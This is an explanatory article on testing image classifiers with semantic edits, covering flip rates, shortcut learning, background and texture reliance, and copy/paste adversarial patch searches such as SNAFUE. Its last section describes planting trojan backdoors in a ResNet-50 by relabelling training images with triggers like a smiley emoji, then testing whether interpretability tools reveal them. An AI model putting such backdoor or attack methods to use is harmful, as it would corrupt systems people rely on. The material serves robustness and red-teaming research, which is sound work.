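# Testing Image Classifiers with Small Semantic Edits

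## What a semantic edit test measures

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories. Developers usually judge one by its accuracy on held-out images, which come from the same source as the training images but are not used in training. In a semantic edit test, the tester instead changes one thing in an image that a person can name in words ("make the car green", "add a cat") and compares the classifier's answers before and after. The original picture is the seed image, and the change is the semantic edit. The property that the edit alters, such as colour, pose, background or weather, is an attribute. The program that makes the change, now often a generative model, is the editor.

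*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example that starts with an image of huskies pulling a sled. ResNet-50, a widely used neural network trained on the thousand categories of the ImageNet photo collection, correctly labels it "dog sled". An image editor then changes the huskies into schnauzers and keeps the rest of the scene as close to the original as it can. The edited image still shows a dog sled, but ResNet-50 no longer gives it that label.

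Driving models can fail in the same way. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) tested a network that outputs an acceleration and a steering angle, so it is not a classifier. The test used a rule from the Virginia driving code that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within ten metres ahead in the same lane. It started with 100 images on which the network's output followed the rule, and each image was edited ten times per attribute. The output broke the rule in 39.7% of the images where the vehicle ahead was edited to be green, compared with 11.3% where it was edited to be blue. Both colours were produced with the same editor, so it is hard to attribute the difference to editing alone.

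### Scores, predictions and margins

A classifier computes one score for each class. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and people read these numbers as probabilities. The class with the highest score is the predicted class. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. If the margin is negative, the classifier has made an error. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, also counts a tie, where the margin is exactly zero, as an error.

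Suppose the sled picture scores 7.0 for "dog sled" and 4.5 for "snowmobile", the runner-up. The margin is 2.5, and if no other category comes close, the probability of "dog sled" is about 92%. An edit that lowers the "dog sled" score by 2.1 points cuts the margin to 0.4 and the probability to about 60%. The predicted class is still "dog sled", but lowering the score by one more point would change it to "snowmobile".

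The predicted class is therefore a coarse measure of an edit's effect. The same drop in score can change the prediction for one image but not for another that started with a larger margin. For this reason, Prabhu and colleagues report the change in the probability of the correct class alongside the change in accuracy. Alavi describes a simplified linear model in which neither of two edits changes any prediction alone, but both together can make a correct prediction wrong. A tester who applied each edit separately and checked only the predicted class would miss this problem.

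Edit tests use two other kinds of model. A diffusion model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a realistic image. Many diffusion models take a written prompt that steers the result, so they can be used to edit images. A vision-language model takes images and text together and can answer questions about a picture, such as what differs between a seed image and its edited copy.

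### Two formal definitions

Mozumder and colleagues write robustness to semantic edits as an equation:

N(x) = N(Δ(x, f)), for every image x in X and every attribute f in F

N is the model under test, X is the set of its possible inputs, and F is the chosen set of attributes. Δ is the editor, which takes an image and an attribute and returns an edited image. The equation holds if editing an attribute in F never changes N's output on any image in X.

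A single changed answer refutes a claim about every edit, but no finite number of passed tests can prove it. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, acknowledge that their method can show that failures exist but cannot prove that none do. The editor adds a further gap because it is partly random. Two requests for a green car produce two different pictures, so a tester who tries one has only sampled the possible results.

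The equation also leaves out the correct answer, so a classifier that outputs "dog" for every picture satisfies it. A second definition fixes this by starting from a requirement. In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) write requirements as if-then sentences: if a precondition holds of the scene, the output shall meet a postcondition. In the driving example, the precondition is that a vehicle is close ahead in the same lane, and the postcondition is an acceleration of zero or less. They keep the precondition in words because worn paint, curved roads and changing light make it impractical to write "in the same lane" as a formula over pixels.

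*SEFAR* joins the requirement to the edit:

[φx(x) ⇒ φy(N(x))] ⇒ [φx(Δ(x, f)) ⇒ φy(N(Δ(x, f)))]

Here φx is the precondition, φy is the postcondition, and the arrow means "implies". The variable f ranges only over attributes that don't affect the precondition. Testers start from seed images on which the precondition holds and the output is correct. For these images, the formula means that if the precondition still holds after the edit, the output must still satisfy the postcondition.

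This allows some changes in the output that the equation forbids. One requirement in *RBT4DNN* covers ImageNet pictures of a single real animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs. The classifier must give each picture one of 59 bird labels, so an edit that shifts the answer from "hen" to "pelican" violates the equation but satisfies the requirement. The formula is also satisfied automatically once an edit removes the precondition. For example, if the editor turns a stopped school bus into a saloon car, a rule against passing stopped school buses no longer applies, and a model that overtakes the car has not broken it.

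A label-preserving edit does not change the correct answer. Whether an edit qualifies depends on the task as much as on the picture. If an edit turns black hair brown in a portrait, the output of an eyeglasses classifier should stay the same, but the output of a hair-colour classifier should change. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes tests that alter the apparent sex of people in face photographs and measure how consistent a classifier's predictions are across each pair. These are semantic edit tests, though the fairness literature uses a different name for them, and they make sense only when the correct answer does not depend on sex.

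It is sometimes unclear whether an edit changes the correct label. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) studies segmentation models, which mark out the region of an image that belongs to a named thing. It covers edits to surface pattern, surroundings and material. Some of these edits preserve the object's identity, but others call for a new name that depends on the new material. For example, an apple recast in bronze is arguably a sculpture. Edits can also make a label wrong by accident. Prabhu and colleagues had a photograph labeled "space bar", and an edit that turned the typewriter into a stapler also removed the space bar.

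Edits that should change the label are a useful additional test, which a classifier fails if its prediction stays the same. A classifier that outputs "dog" for every image passes every label-preserving test but fails this one.

### Pixel attacks, corruptions and new datasets

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) gives formulas for several older tests, which makes their differences easy to see. Below, f(x) is the classifier's predicted label for image x, y is the correct label, and P is the share of images for which the statement in brackets is true. The last two rows put dataset shift and semantic edits in the same notation.

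| Test | What changes | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | Nothing; fresh images from the same source | P(f(x) = y) |
| Adversarial attack | A faint pixel pattern δ, computed against this classifier | Lowest P(f(x + δ) = y) within a small budget for δ |
| Common corruptions | Noise, blur, weather or digital damage c | Average P(f(c(x)) = y) |
| Perturbation stability | A slight tilt, shift, blur or brightness change ε | Average P(f(ε(x)) = f(x)) |
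| Dataset shift | The whole collection, for instance sketches in place of photographs | P(f(x) = y) on the new collection |
| Semantic edit | One attribute that a person can name | P(f(Δ(x)) = f(x)), and accuracy on the edited images |

The semantic edit test is modeled on tests of perturbation stability. Its flip rate is the proportion of edited images whose predicted class differs from that of their seed image. Hendrycks and Dietterich call the share of changed predictions the "flip probability" and use "flip rate" for that share divided by the same figure for AlexNet, an older network.

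Semantic edits and corruptions are not sharply distinct. Fog and snow are on the benchmark's list of 15 corruptions, yet both are changes a person can name. But the benchmark's fog is a computed haze in five strengths, while an editor told to "make it foggy" may redraw the scene.

Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, place semantic edits between pixel attacks and dataset shift. They plotted the features that a recognition network extracts from each kind of picture. Adversarial images landed almost on top of the originals, and two collections of sketches and other renditions landed far away. Pictures made from edited captions fell in between, close to the originals after one edit and further away after two or three. Plots of this type distort distances, so this result is only suggestive. Stronger evidence comes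 from versions of ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel attacks or dataset shifts, which did not do significantly better on the edited pictures than the standard version. A good score on the older tests is therefore poor evidence that a classifier will handle semantic edits well.

"Small" can refer to the pixels, the number of attributes or the meaning, so it is ambiguous to say that all these tests except dataset shift make "small" changes. Even different measures of pixel change can give different results. *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026) compares methods that search for pixel changes which would correct a classifier's mistake. On 50 flower images, two of the methods made changes with a similar L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared changes), but one altered considerably fewer pixels than the other.

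The disagreements are larger across the three senses of "small". Repainting a lorry changes one attribute but perhaps tens of thousands of pixels, while an adversarial pattern can change every pixel without changing anything a person could name. A traffic light that turns from red to green may fill a hundred pixels of a 900-by-256 camera frame, less than a twentieth of one per cent, yet it reverses what the car should do. Sivakumar and colleagues judge edits by the plausibility of the caption, using a language model to score how surprising the wording is. Fluent sentences can describe absurd pictures, and a dragonfly "surrounded by tiny orbiting planets" passed this check. A claim of robustness to small changes means little unless its author says which sense of "small" is meant.

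### One hundred pairs

Suppose a tester applies one label-preserving edit to each of 100 seed images and sorts the pairs by whether the classifier was right.

| | Edited image right | Edited image wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed image right | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Seed image wrong | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Accuracy falls five points, from 80% to 75%, because 12 right answers became wrong and 7 wrong answers became right. Suppose that 4 of the 13 pairs that were wrong both times also changed from one wrong class to another. Then 23 of the 100 answers changed, and the flip rate is 23%. The flip rate can be several times the accuracy drop because it counts every changed answer, while the accuracy drop subtracts gains from losses.

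Alavi builds on an inequality that connects the two. A classifier can be wrong on an edited image only if it was wrong on the seed image or changed its answer. Error on the edited images is therefore at most the error on the seed images plus the flip rate. Here the error is 25% and the bound is 43%. This argument assumes that the edit preserves the correct label. If the edit changes the label, a classifier that keeps its previously correct prediction is now wrong without a flip, and the bound no longer holds.

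Many testers discard the bottom row and keep only seed images that the model classifies correctly, as the *SEFAR* experiments do. In the table, that would leave 80 seeds and 12 failures, or 15%, and accuracy drop and flip rate would be equal. Accuracy on these seeds can only fall, because every answer starts out correct, so even an editor that slightly changed the model's scores at random would produce some failures. Testers therefore need a null edit, a control that should not affect the classification, to measure the effect of editing itself.

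Prabhu and colleagues ran such a control by passing each photograph through their editor with its caption unchanged. ResNet-50 classified 79.86% of the originals correctly, 79.86% of these reconstructions and 74.01% of the edited images. They conclude that image generation did not cause the drop. That looks right on average, though equal accuracies can hide errors gained on some images and corrected on others. The share of images with the correct class among the top five answers rose from 95.83% to 96.18%, so reconstruction changed at least some rankings. The labels of the edited images are a bigger worry. Fifteen people judged 50 of these images and found the original label still plausible 95% of the time. If the other 5% were all scored as classifier errors, they could explain most of the 5.85-point drop.

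### Predictable failures

If an edit changes the classifier's label on one image, the cause may be a quirk of that image or of the image editor. A failure is predictable if new images that fit a description written in advance produce more errors than images of the same class in general. Wiles and colleagues turned this into a procedure. They generated pictures of flies, collected the ones that a ResNet-50 labelled as bees, and used a captioning model to describe them. They then generated new pictures from the description and trimmed it until only the phrase "it is on a flower" remained.

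On new pictures with that phrase, the error rate rose from 0.48% to 4.11%. "Bee" answers rose 497-fold but remained rare, going from 0.0014% to 0.72%. These percentages are a poor guide to error rates on photographs. The same network got 8% of ImageNet's real fly pictures wrong, so the generated flies were much easier to classify than real ones.

The direction of the effect could carry over to other image generators and to real photographs, but the evidence is mixed. With DALL·E 2, another generator, the network labelled none of 30 plain flies as bees, compared with 9 of 30 flies on flowers. With Stable Diffusion, a third generator, adding the flower raised failures from one to two. In real photographs from a web search, bee errors went from 0 in 30 without the flower to 2 in 30 with it. The network also tended to label crayfish in nets "chainlink fence", and in the photographs those errors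 went from 0 in 30 without the net to 4 in 30 with it. These counts are small. If the flower made no difference, both bee errors would still fall in the flower set about one time in four. If the net made no difference, all four fence errors would fall in the net set about one time in eighteen.

One model's errors can also predict another's. Sivakumar and colleagues had six classifiers each pick the hardest variant of every image, then looked at the edits on which all six agreed. The most common was a hot-air balloon, with 569 images. Three other models that had no part in the selection scored 11.9 points lower on those images than on other variants of the same sources. This shows that the difficulty carried over to new models, but only on images already known to be hard. The team did not add balloons to a new set of images and count the errors, so they did not test whether a balloon predicts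 errors on new images too.

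## Why changing an irrelevant attribute changes the prediction

Separately trained classifiers probably fail on the same edits because they learned from similar photographs. Training adjusts a network's weights to raise the probability of the labelled class on each image. The label "cow" doesn't indicate which part of the picture is the cow. If most cow photographs show grass and most other photographs don't, grass helps to predict the label, and the network learns to use it along with horns and hooves.

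The core feature is the image content that makes a label correct. A shortcut is an attribute that predicts the label in the training data but does not make it correct. According to *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), Geirhos and colleagues (2020) used the term "shortcut learning" for failures in which a model uses a rule that works on the training distribution but becomes unreliable when the distribution shifts. A shortcut also works on held-out images from the training distribution, so held-out accuracy does not show whether the model relies on it. A semantic edit can show this by changing the shortcut and leaving the core feature in place.

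### An additive model of the margin

Alavi analyses a simplified case with two classes and a few two-valued features, one of them the core and the rest shortcuts. Each feature agrees with the label with a fixed probability ρ. The features are independent once the label is known, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds from each one, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each feature therefore adds

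log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

to the margin when it agrees with the label and subtracts the same amount when it disagrees. A feature that agrees 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1 and a weight of 2.94. One that agrees half the time has a weight of zero. Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, learns exactly these weights if it has unlimited training data.

For example, a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds might be trained on a set where the bird's appearance points to the correct class in 85% of images, the background in 95% and a watermark in 90%. The weights for these features would then be 1.73, 2.94 and 2.20. The table starts from an image on which all three features agree with the label and shows the margin after edits that make the background, the watermark or both point to the other class.

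| Edit | Original classifier | Watermark reliance removed | Background reliance removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.88 | 4.68 | 3.93 | 1.73 |
| Background | 0.99 | −1.21 | 3.93 | 1.73 |
| Watermark | 2.48 | 4.68 | −0.46 | 1.73 |
| Both | −3.41 | −1.21 | −0.46 | 1.73 |

Changing the background cuts the original classifier's margin from 6.88 to 0.99, and the probability of the correct class from 99.9% to 73%. The classifier still predicts the correct class after this edit or the watermark edit alone, but the two together lower the margin to −3.41, which makes the prediction wrong. Tests that apply only one edit at a time would miss this error.

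Held-out accuracy would not reveal the problem either. The classifier is right whenever at least two of the three features agree with the label, which happens in 97.4% of images. Both shortcuts disagree with the label in only 0.5% of images, so these cases barely affect average accuracy.

A developer can remove the classifier's reliance on the watermark by retraining it on edited copies in which the watermark appears at random, regardless of the label. The watermark then agrees with the label half the time, so its weight falls to zero. But the background edit, which the original classifier got right with a margin of 0.99, now has a margin of −1.21. The original classifier got that image right only because the watermark made up for the misleading background. If the developer removes reliance on the background instead, the watermark edit now produces an error.

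Alavi calls this the Whac-a-Mole effect, a name from earlier work. In the model, removing reliance on a shortcut of weight s that agrees with an image's label turns a correct answer into an error exactly when the margin was above zero but no greater than s. Each repair still improves the worst case, shown in the bottom row of the table, which rises from −3.41 to −1.21 or −0.46 after one repair and to 1.73 after both. The model classifies every combination of edits correctly only if the core feature's weight exceeds the combined weight of the remaining shortcuts. Here that requires both repairs, because the core feature's weight of 1.73 is less than either shortcut's weight.

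A visually strong shortcut can cause errors even when the core feature alone would have been enough. Alavi also covers the case in which every feature, including the core, predicts the training labels perfectly. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure used to train most networks, then tends towards the linear classifier that separates the two classes by the widest gap. That classifier uses every feature, and each one contributes in proportion to the square of its size in the input. Suppose the core contributes 1.0 and two shortcuts contribute 0.8 each, and each edit reverses one shortcut's contribution. The margin is 2.6 on an unedited image, 1.0 after one edit and −0.6 after both, so the image is then misclassified.

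### Tests with planted shortcuts

Real networks are not linear and real attributes are rarely independent, so Alavi tested the theory on networks by planting shortcuts in the training images at known rates. The first test used small photographs of cats and dogs with four shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. Networks trained from scratch reached 99.2% accuracy on held-out images with the same shortcuts. When Alavi swapped the animal and kept the shortcuts, the predictions followed the shortcuts every time. Changing a single shortcut, however, mostly left accuracy at 93% or higher, because the other three still matched the label.

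Alavi then retrained the networks with every subset of the shortcuts randomised, and measured accuracy for every combination of changed shortcuts. The lowest of these accuracies, called the worst-group accuracy, averaged 0.0% with no shortcuts randomised, 0.1% with one, 0.7% with two, 6.3% with three and 70.9% with all four. Randomising three of the four helped little because each shortcut affected the prediction more than the animal did.

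The Whac-a-Mole effect is expected when the newly randomised shortcut had supported the correct answer and another shortcut still contradicted it. In those cases, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. Adding up the effects of single edits for each image predicted accuracy after several edits almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit). This is strong evidence that margins add, at least when the shortcuts are independent and a program draws them exactly.

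The second test used photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, some with a "PHOTOSTOCK" watermark. The background agreed with the label 95% of the time and the watermark 90%. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on these pictures classified 99.6% of birds correctly when both the background and the watermark agreed with the label. Accuracy fell by 7.7 points to 91.9% when the background contradicted the label, by 2.3 points to 97.3% when the watermark did, and by 33.1 points to 66.5% when both did. Even if the two edits' effects on an image's margin add up, their effects on the error rate do not, because one edit can use up most of the margin without causing an error.

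Here too, as predicted, randomising one attribute in training made the classifier less accurate when the other was misleading. Randomising the background lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Randomising both raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 98.2%.

This repair lowered the bird classifier's held-out accuracy by only 0.4 points, while the cat-and-dog networks' accuracy fell from 99.2% to 73.0%. The bird classifier started from a network that could already represent birds well. The cat-and-dog networks were only about 73% accurate using the animal alone, so the repair removed most of what had made them accurate.

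A third test doubled the number of shortcuts in the cat-and-dog images to eight. Randomising any one of them changed at most 1.3% of predictions. A search based on the flip rate, which looked for edits that changed more predictions than null edits did, found no shortcuts in three of five runs, one in another, and all eight in the remaining run. A search based on the change in margin found all eight in every run, over two or three rounds of testing and retraining.

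The extra sensitivity can cause false alarms, because almost any edit moves the margin a little. When Alavi used slight blurring and brightness changes as null edits on the bird photographs and a similar set of car photographs, the margin test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 harmless changes, such as replacing one water scene with another. Adding a null edit of the same kind as the real one removed these false alarms.

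### Where the linear theory failed

The theory predicts that once a classifier no longer relies on any shortcut that contradicts an image's label, removing its reliance on a shortcut that agrees with the label should not affect how it classifies that image. But in the cat-and-dog networks, accuracy on such images fell by 8.5 points on average, mostly when the last shortcut was randomised. Alavi attributes the drop to animals that were hard to recognise, for which the networks had been getting the right answer from the shortcuts. The theory assumes that the core feature is intact in all these images, but its strength varies in photographs.

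The theory has the same weakness on the bird photographs. Based on the average effect of each feature, it predicts no errors even with both shortcuts reversed, but the network misclassified a third of those images. The errors came from images with smaller margins than average. The theory correctly predicted which accuracies would rise and which would fall, but not by how much. It also predicts a sharp limit on how many label-changing edits training can tolerate, whereas the cat-and-dog networks got worse gradually as such edits increased.

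Shortcuts may also interact, which a sum cannot represent. *MiMu* (2025) studied transformers, a common type of neural network, on data that combined two shortcuts. Its results suggest the models also learned the correlation between the two as a third shortcut. How such interactions affect a model is still unknown.

Repairing all the known shortcuts still leaves unknown ones. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (a 2024 survey) warns that removing identified shortcuts can lead a model to exploit others. Developers usually check a repair by measuring accuracy on data without the known shortcut, but this does not show that the model now uses the core feature. In Alavi's eight-shortcut test, randomising only four of the shortcuts made the network fully accurate when those four were reversed. When some or all of the other four were reversed instead, average accuracy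 fell from 89.7% to 47.3%.

### Backgrounds in pretrained classifiers

Well before generative editors existed, researchers worried that classifiers relied on backgrounds. In the standard example, which *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) traces to Beery and colleagues (2018), a model trained on cows in pastures fails to recognize cows on beaches. A later test set, ImageNet-9, was used to measure accuracy on ImageNet objects with their backgrounds removed or replaced.

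Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, used the same approach on 40 pretrained ImageNet classifiers with no planted shortcuts. Li cut eight kinds of animal and vehicle out of photographs and pasted each onto eight kinds of background, and the classifier had to choose among the eight object names. Li used half of the classifiers to measure each combination. A building behind an aeroplane lowered their accuracy by 51 points compared with a plain grey background, while clouds lowered it by only 4. No background lowered accuracy on dogs by much more than 2 points.

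Li then searched for the hardest one-to-one pairing of objects and backgrounds, and tested it on the other half of the classifiers with new photographs. Mean accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 50.3% for random pairings and 57.7% for the easiest pairing. All the pairings used the same objects and backgrounds, so the 14-point range comes from how they were combined. The pasting itself is unlikely to explain the range, because Li pasted each object back onto its original background as a control and excluded six of the 20 classifiers whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 in 800.

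Most of the drop came from aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Without those objects and backgrounds, the hardest pairing caused a drop of only about 3 points. Rarity does not obviously explain the aeroplane result, since 37% of the aeroplane pictures in Li's source collection contain a building, though the share may differ in ImageNet, which the classifiers learned from. Under the additive model, a building that fills the frame may count as evidence for a bus or a car.

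*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found a similar pattern in versions of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. On 33,000 images with varied backgrounds, the classes that depended strongly on background in one version usually did so in others. Exceptions included a class whose accuracy fell by 20% in one version and 80% in another. The overall pattern suggests that background reliance comes largely from the data and the class, as the shortcut account predicts.

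More training data seems to help. In Li's test, the five held-out classifiers with training data beyond ImageNet lost 4.6 points on the hardest pairing, and the 15 without it lost 7.2. But the groups are small, and classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to lose less, so the extra data may not be the cause. When Alavi fine-tuned six pretrained networks on the bird photographs, all six relied on the shortcuts to some extent, and worst-group accuracy ranged from 54.7% for the smallest network to 85.4% for the largest, a version of CLIP.

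A classifier can also rely on the background because of how it computes its scores. A diffusion classifier uses an image generator to reconstruct the picture with a prompt for each class, then picks the class whose prompt gives the least error. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) points out that this error is summed over all pixels, so a large background can dominate the result. Removing the background lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy to 81.30%, while a conventional baseline's accuracy stayed about the same, at 97.14%.

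### Texture

The evidence on texture has changed more. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. People mostly classified these images by shape, while convolutional networks, then the dominant type of image classifier, mostly classified them by texture. Many researchers concluded that these networks have a built-in bias towards texture.

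*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) found several flaws in that experiment. The texture also covered the background, so it filled more of the image than the shape did. It also carried colours and pieces of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

In their own test, they weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% when the image was cut into a six-by-six grid and shuffled, which destroys small-scale shape. People kept 76% after the same shuffling, and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%. The two ResNets share an architecture, so the training recipe must account for much of the difference between them.

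These results weaken the claim of a built-in texture bias, but they don't compare texture and shape fairly. By the team's measurements, the filter left about half of the texture, while the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. A repainted or resurfaced object may still confuse a classifier, but a tester should measure the effect on the model being tested rather than assume it from the 2019 result.

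### When an attribute is a fair cue

Whether an attribute is a shortcut depends on the task, which can't be determined from the training data alone. Alavi proves this for a case with two features. Suppose the bird and the background both predict the label, and one developer wants to classify the bird while another wants to classify the scene. On images where bird and background disagree, the two tasks have opposite correct answers, so a classifier's accuracies on the two tasks must add up to 100%. Both developers have the same training data, so someone has to state which task is intended.

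The wording of a prompt can make it unclear whether an attribute is irrelevant. Alavi also tested CLIP on the bird photographs without fine-tuning. With prompts about species, worst-group accuracy was 73.6% for the smaller of two versions and 83.5% for the larger. With prompts that described the birds' habitat, it fell to 32.8% and 34.5%. A prompt that mentions habitat is partly about the background, so the model's use of the background is not clearly an error.

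For some types of image, colour or texture is part of the evidence for the correct label. Burgert and colleagues found that removing colour sharply reduced accuracy on most of their medical image sets, and they note that doctors use colour in dermatology and in examining tissue samples. Smoothing away texture also sharply reduced accuracy on aerial and satellite images, where surface pattern largely defines a field or a housing estate. Recolouring a skin lesion or smoothing a field may therefore change the correct label.

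Background is a harder case because it can be useful without defining the label. In the worked example, once the classifier no longer relies on the watermark, it follows the background, whose weight of 2.94 exceeds the bird's 1.73. It is right on 95% of images like those in training, while a classifier that used only the bird would be right on 85%. If the background agreed with the label in more than 85% of images in use, relying on it would give higher average accuracy. But the classifier would be wrong on every bird in an unexpected place, where the bird-only classifier would still be right 85% of the time. Those errors might be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but not for a driving system that has to recognise a cow on a motorway.

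A watermark is easier to judge because nothing about a bird causes its photographs to have one, and the correlation could disappear if the images came from a new supplier.

The weight given to context also matters. A person who sees a blurred shape on a lake may reasonably guess that it is a waterbird, but should not call a clearly visible sparrow a waterbird because there is a lake behind it. Likewise, in the additive model, if the core feature outweighs all the shortcuts together, context can change the classifier's confidence but not its answer when the object is clearly visible. A lower margin after a background edit is therefore not a defect in itself, but a changed answer is much stronger evidence of one if people can identify the object in the seed image without its background.

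## Adding objects, text or patterns to an image

Adding an object, text or pattern to an image leaves the original object in place and gives the classifier new evidence for a different class, whereas replacing a background removes evidence the classifier may have relied on. In a copy/paste test, the tester inserts one natural image into another and looks for cases where the classifier predicts a class that appears in neither.

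In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. A ResNet-50 gave the original photograph a 55% probability of being a bee, and the edited one a 97% probability of being a fly. This was an error, although "traffic light" would have been a defensible answer because the photograph now contained one.

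### From reading a feature to predicting an error

Copy/paste tests come from interpretability research, which tries to explain what a network has learned. One of its tools, feature visualisation, adjusts an image step by step until it activates a chosen neuron (one of the network's internal units) as strongly as possible. The resulting picture suggests what the neuron responds to, but the researcher may misread it. Pasting is a way to check. If a neuron that supports class B seems to respond to some feature, adding that feature to a picture of class A should push the classifier's answer towards B.

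Carter and colleagues (2019) designed tests this way using feature visualisations. Mu and Andreas (2020) and Hernandez and colleagues (2022) used descriptions of what single neurons respond to.

To find the bee example, Casper and colleagues first adjusted an image generator's internal values until it produced a patch that made the network classify bee pictures as flies, wherever the patch was placed. Optimising pixels directly produced a fine pattern with no recognisable objects, but the generator's patch showed coloured circles, which suggested that the network classifies a bee with colourful balls as a fly.

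The patch alone could not confirm this, because it might have worked through a pattern that people don't notice. A photograph of a traffic light has coloured circles but was not optimised against the network, so its success makes the circles a more likely explanation. The rule does depend on context, since bees pasted into pictures of traffic lights did not reliably produce the answer "fly".

These demonstrations show that an error exists, but not how common it is. A person had to interpret the patches, and for most class pairs the team tried up to ten natural images. The published examples are the six of the 50 source pictures on which the target class gained the most probability.

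### SNAFUE

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, removed the person from the search. Their method is called SNAFUE, short for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image inside a network. For each pair of a source class and a target class, the search has four stages:

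1. Train 30 synthetic patches with an image generator to turn source-class pictures into the target class, and keep the ten most effective.
2. Pass these patches and 265,457 natural images through the network under test, a ResNet-18, and record each one's embedding from the layer just before the output.
3. Rank the natural images by how similar their embeddings are to those of the synthetic patches. Discard any image for which the network already puts the target class among its top ten answers, and keep the 300 most similar of the rest.
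4. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 source images, and keep the ten that raise the target class's probability the most.

The method embeds each natural image only once, so it takes much less computation than pasting every image into every source image. Each patch covers about 15% of the source image. A patch's success rate is the share of source images that the network assigns to the target class with the patch, minus the share it assigns to that class without the patch.

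SNAFUE found working patches for all nine ImageNet copy/paste examples the team knew from earlier work, usually with features similar to the original ones. It also found new examples, in which pasting in a cat changed the label of envelopes to "carton" and of photocopiers to "printer", and pasting in children changed the label of tandem bicycles to "tricycle". The team attributes the envelope and tandem errors to biases in the training data, which would make them cases of shortcut learning. Other errors, such as red cars leading to the label "fiddler crab", seem to come from the network representing different things in similar ways.

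The large-scale test paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most often confused it with. That gave 5,000 pairs and 50,000 natural patches, of which 3,451 (6.9%) succeeded at least half the time. As a control, the team cut patches from the centre of real target-class pictures and screened them in the same proportion. Of these, 10.4% succeeded at least half the time.

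The control affects how to interpret the 6.9%. A piece of a real printer pasted onto a photocopier is good evidence for the label "printer", so that classification is not surprising. SNAFUE's patches worked about two-thirds as often as patches of the target object. Either some unrelated images influence the network nearly as much as the target object does, or many of SNAFUE's patches resemble the target.

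Both probably happen. The filter in the third stage relies on the network's own outputs, and Casper and colleagues found that look-alikes sometimes got through. In one case, the patches that made the network label hippopotamuses "Indian elephant" were pictures of African elephants. Nobody sorted all 3,451 successful patches by hand, so 6.9% is an upper limit on the share that caused a surprising failure.

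Some patches may also succeed for reasons that have little to do with what they show. A patch can hide the detail that distinguishes a photocopier from a printer, two classes the network already tends to confuse. The study doesn't test unrelated images of the same size, screened in the same way, which would be a suitable null edit.

Natural patches were far less effective when the two classes were dissimilar. The team tried to make ten kinds of clothing register as ten kinds of traffic object, because clothing often appears with people and a driving system must not miss a pedestrian. Only one of 1,000 natural patches succeeded at least half the time, although the synthetic patches usually did. The additive model of the margin would predict this, because a jersey's score starts well above a fire engine's and a patch has to supply much more evidence to reverse their order.

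More than half of the clothing-to-traffic patches worked on at least one source image. But each patch was among the best ten of 300 and was tried on 50 images, so one success is weak evidence that it would work on another image of a jersey.

### Planted flaws

Copy/paste searches can find errors, but they don't show how many they miss. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested this by planting 12 flaws in a ResNet-50 and asking people to find them. Each flaw was an association, often called a trojan, between a trigger and an unrelated class. The team created them by altering or relabelling a small share of the training images, and used three kinds of trigger:

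- **Patches:** a smiley emoji anywhere in a picture led to the answer "bullfrog".
- **Styles:** a picture redrawn with the texture of elephant skin became "ice cream".
- **Natural objects:** a picture that happened to contain a fork became "cicada".

The patch and style triggers worked on at least 82% of test images, and the natural objects on 31% to 43%.

Nine tools, including feature visualisation, feature-level patches and SNAFUE, then produced pictures meant to reveal each trigger. The team divided 1,000 participants into ten groups; nine each saw the output of a different tool, and the tenth saw the output of all nine. For each flaw, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

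No single tool helped people find the right trigger more than half the time on average, and none worked on the style triggers. Feature-level patches and SNAFUE were among the best, but the same group had developed both, so an independent replication would be useful. The combined output did best overall, but not by a statistically significant margin.

Pictures of internal neurons were less useful than pictures of the output neuron for the target class. Casper and colleagues think this is because a network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron also responds to irrelevant things. This is a problem for the original approach, which interprets a single neuron and predicts an error from it.

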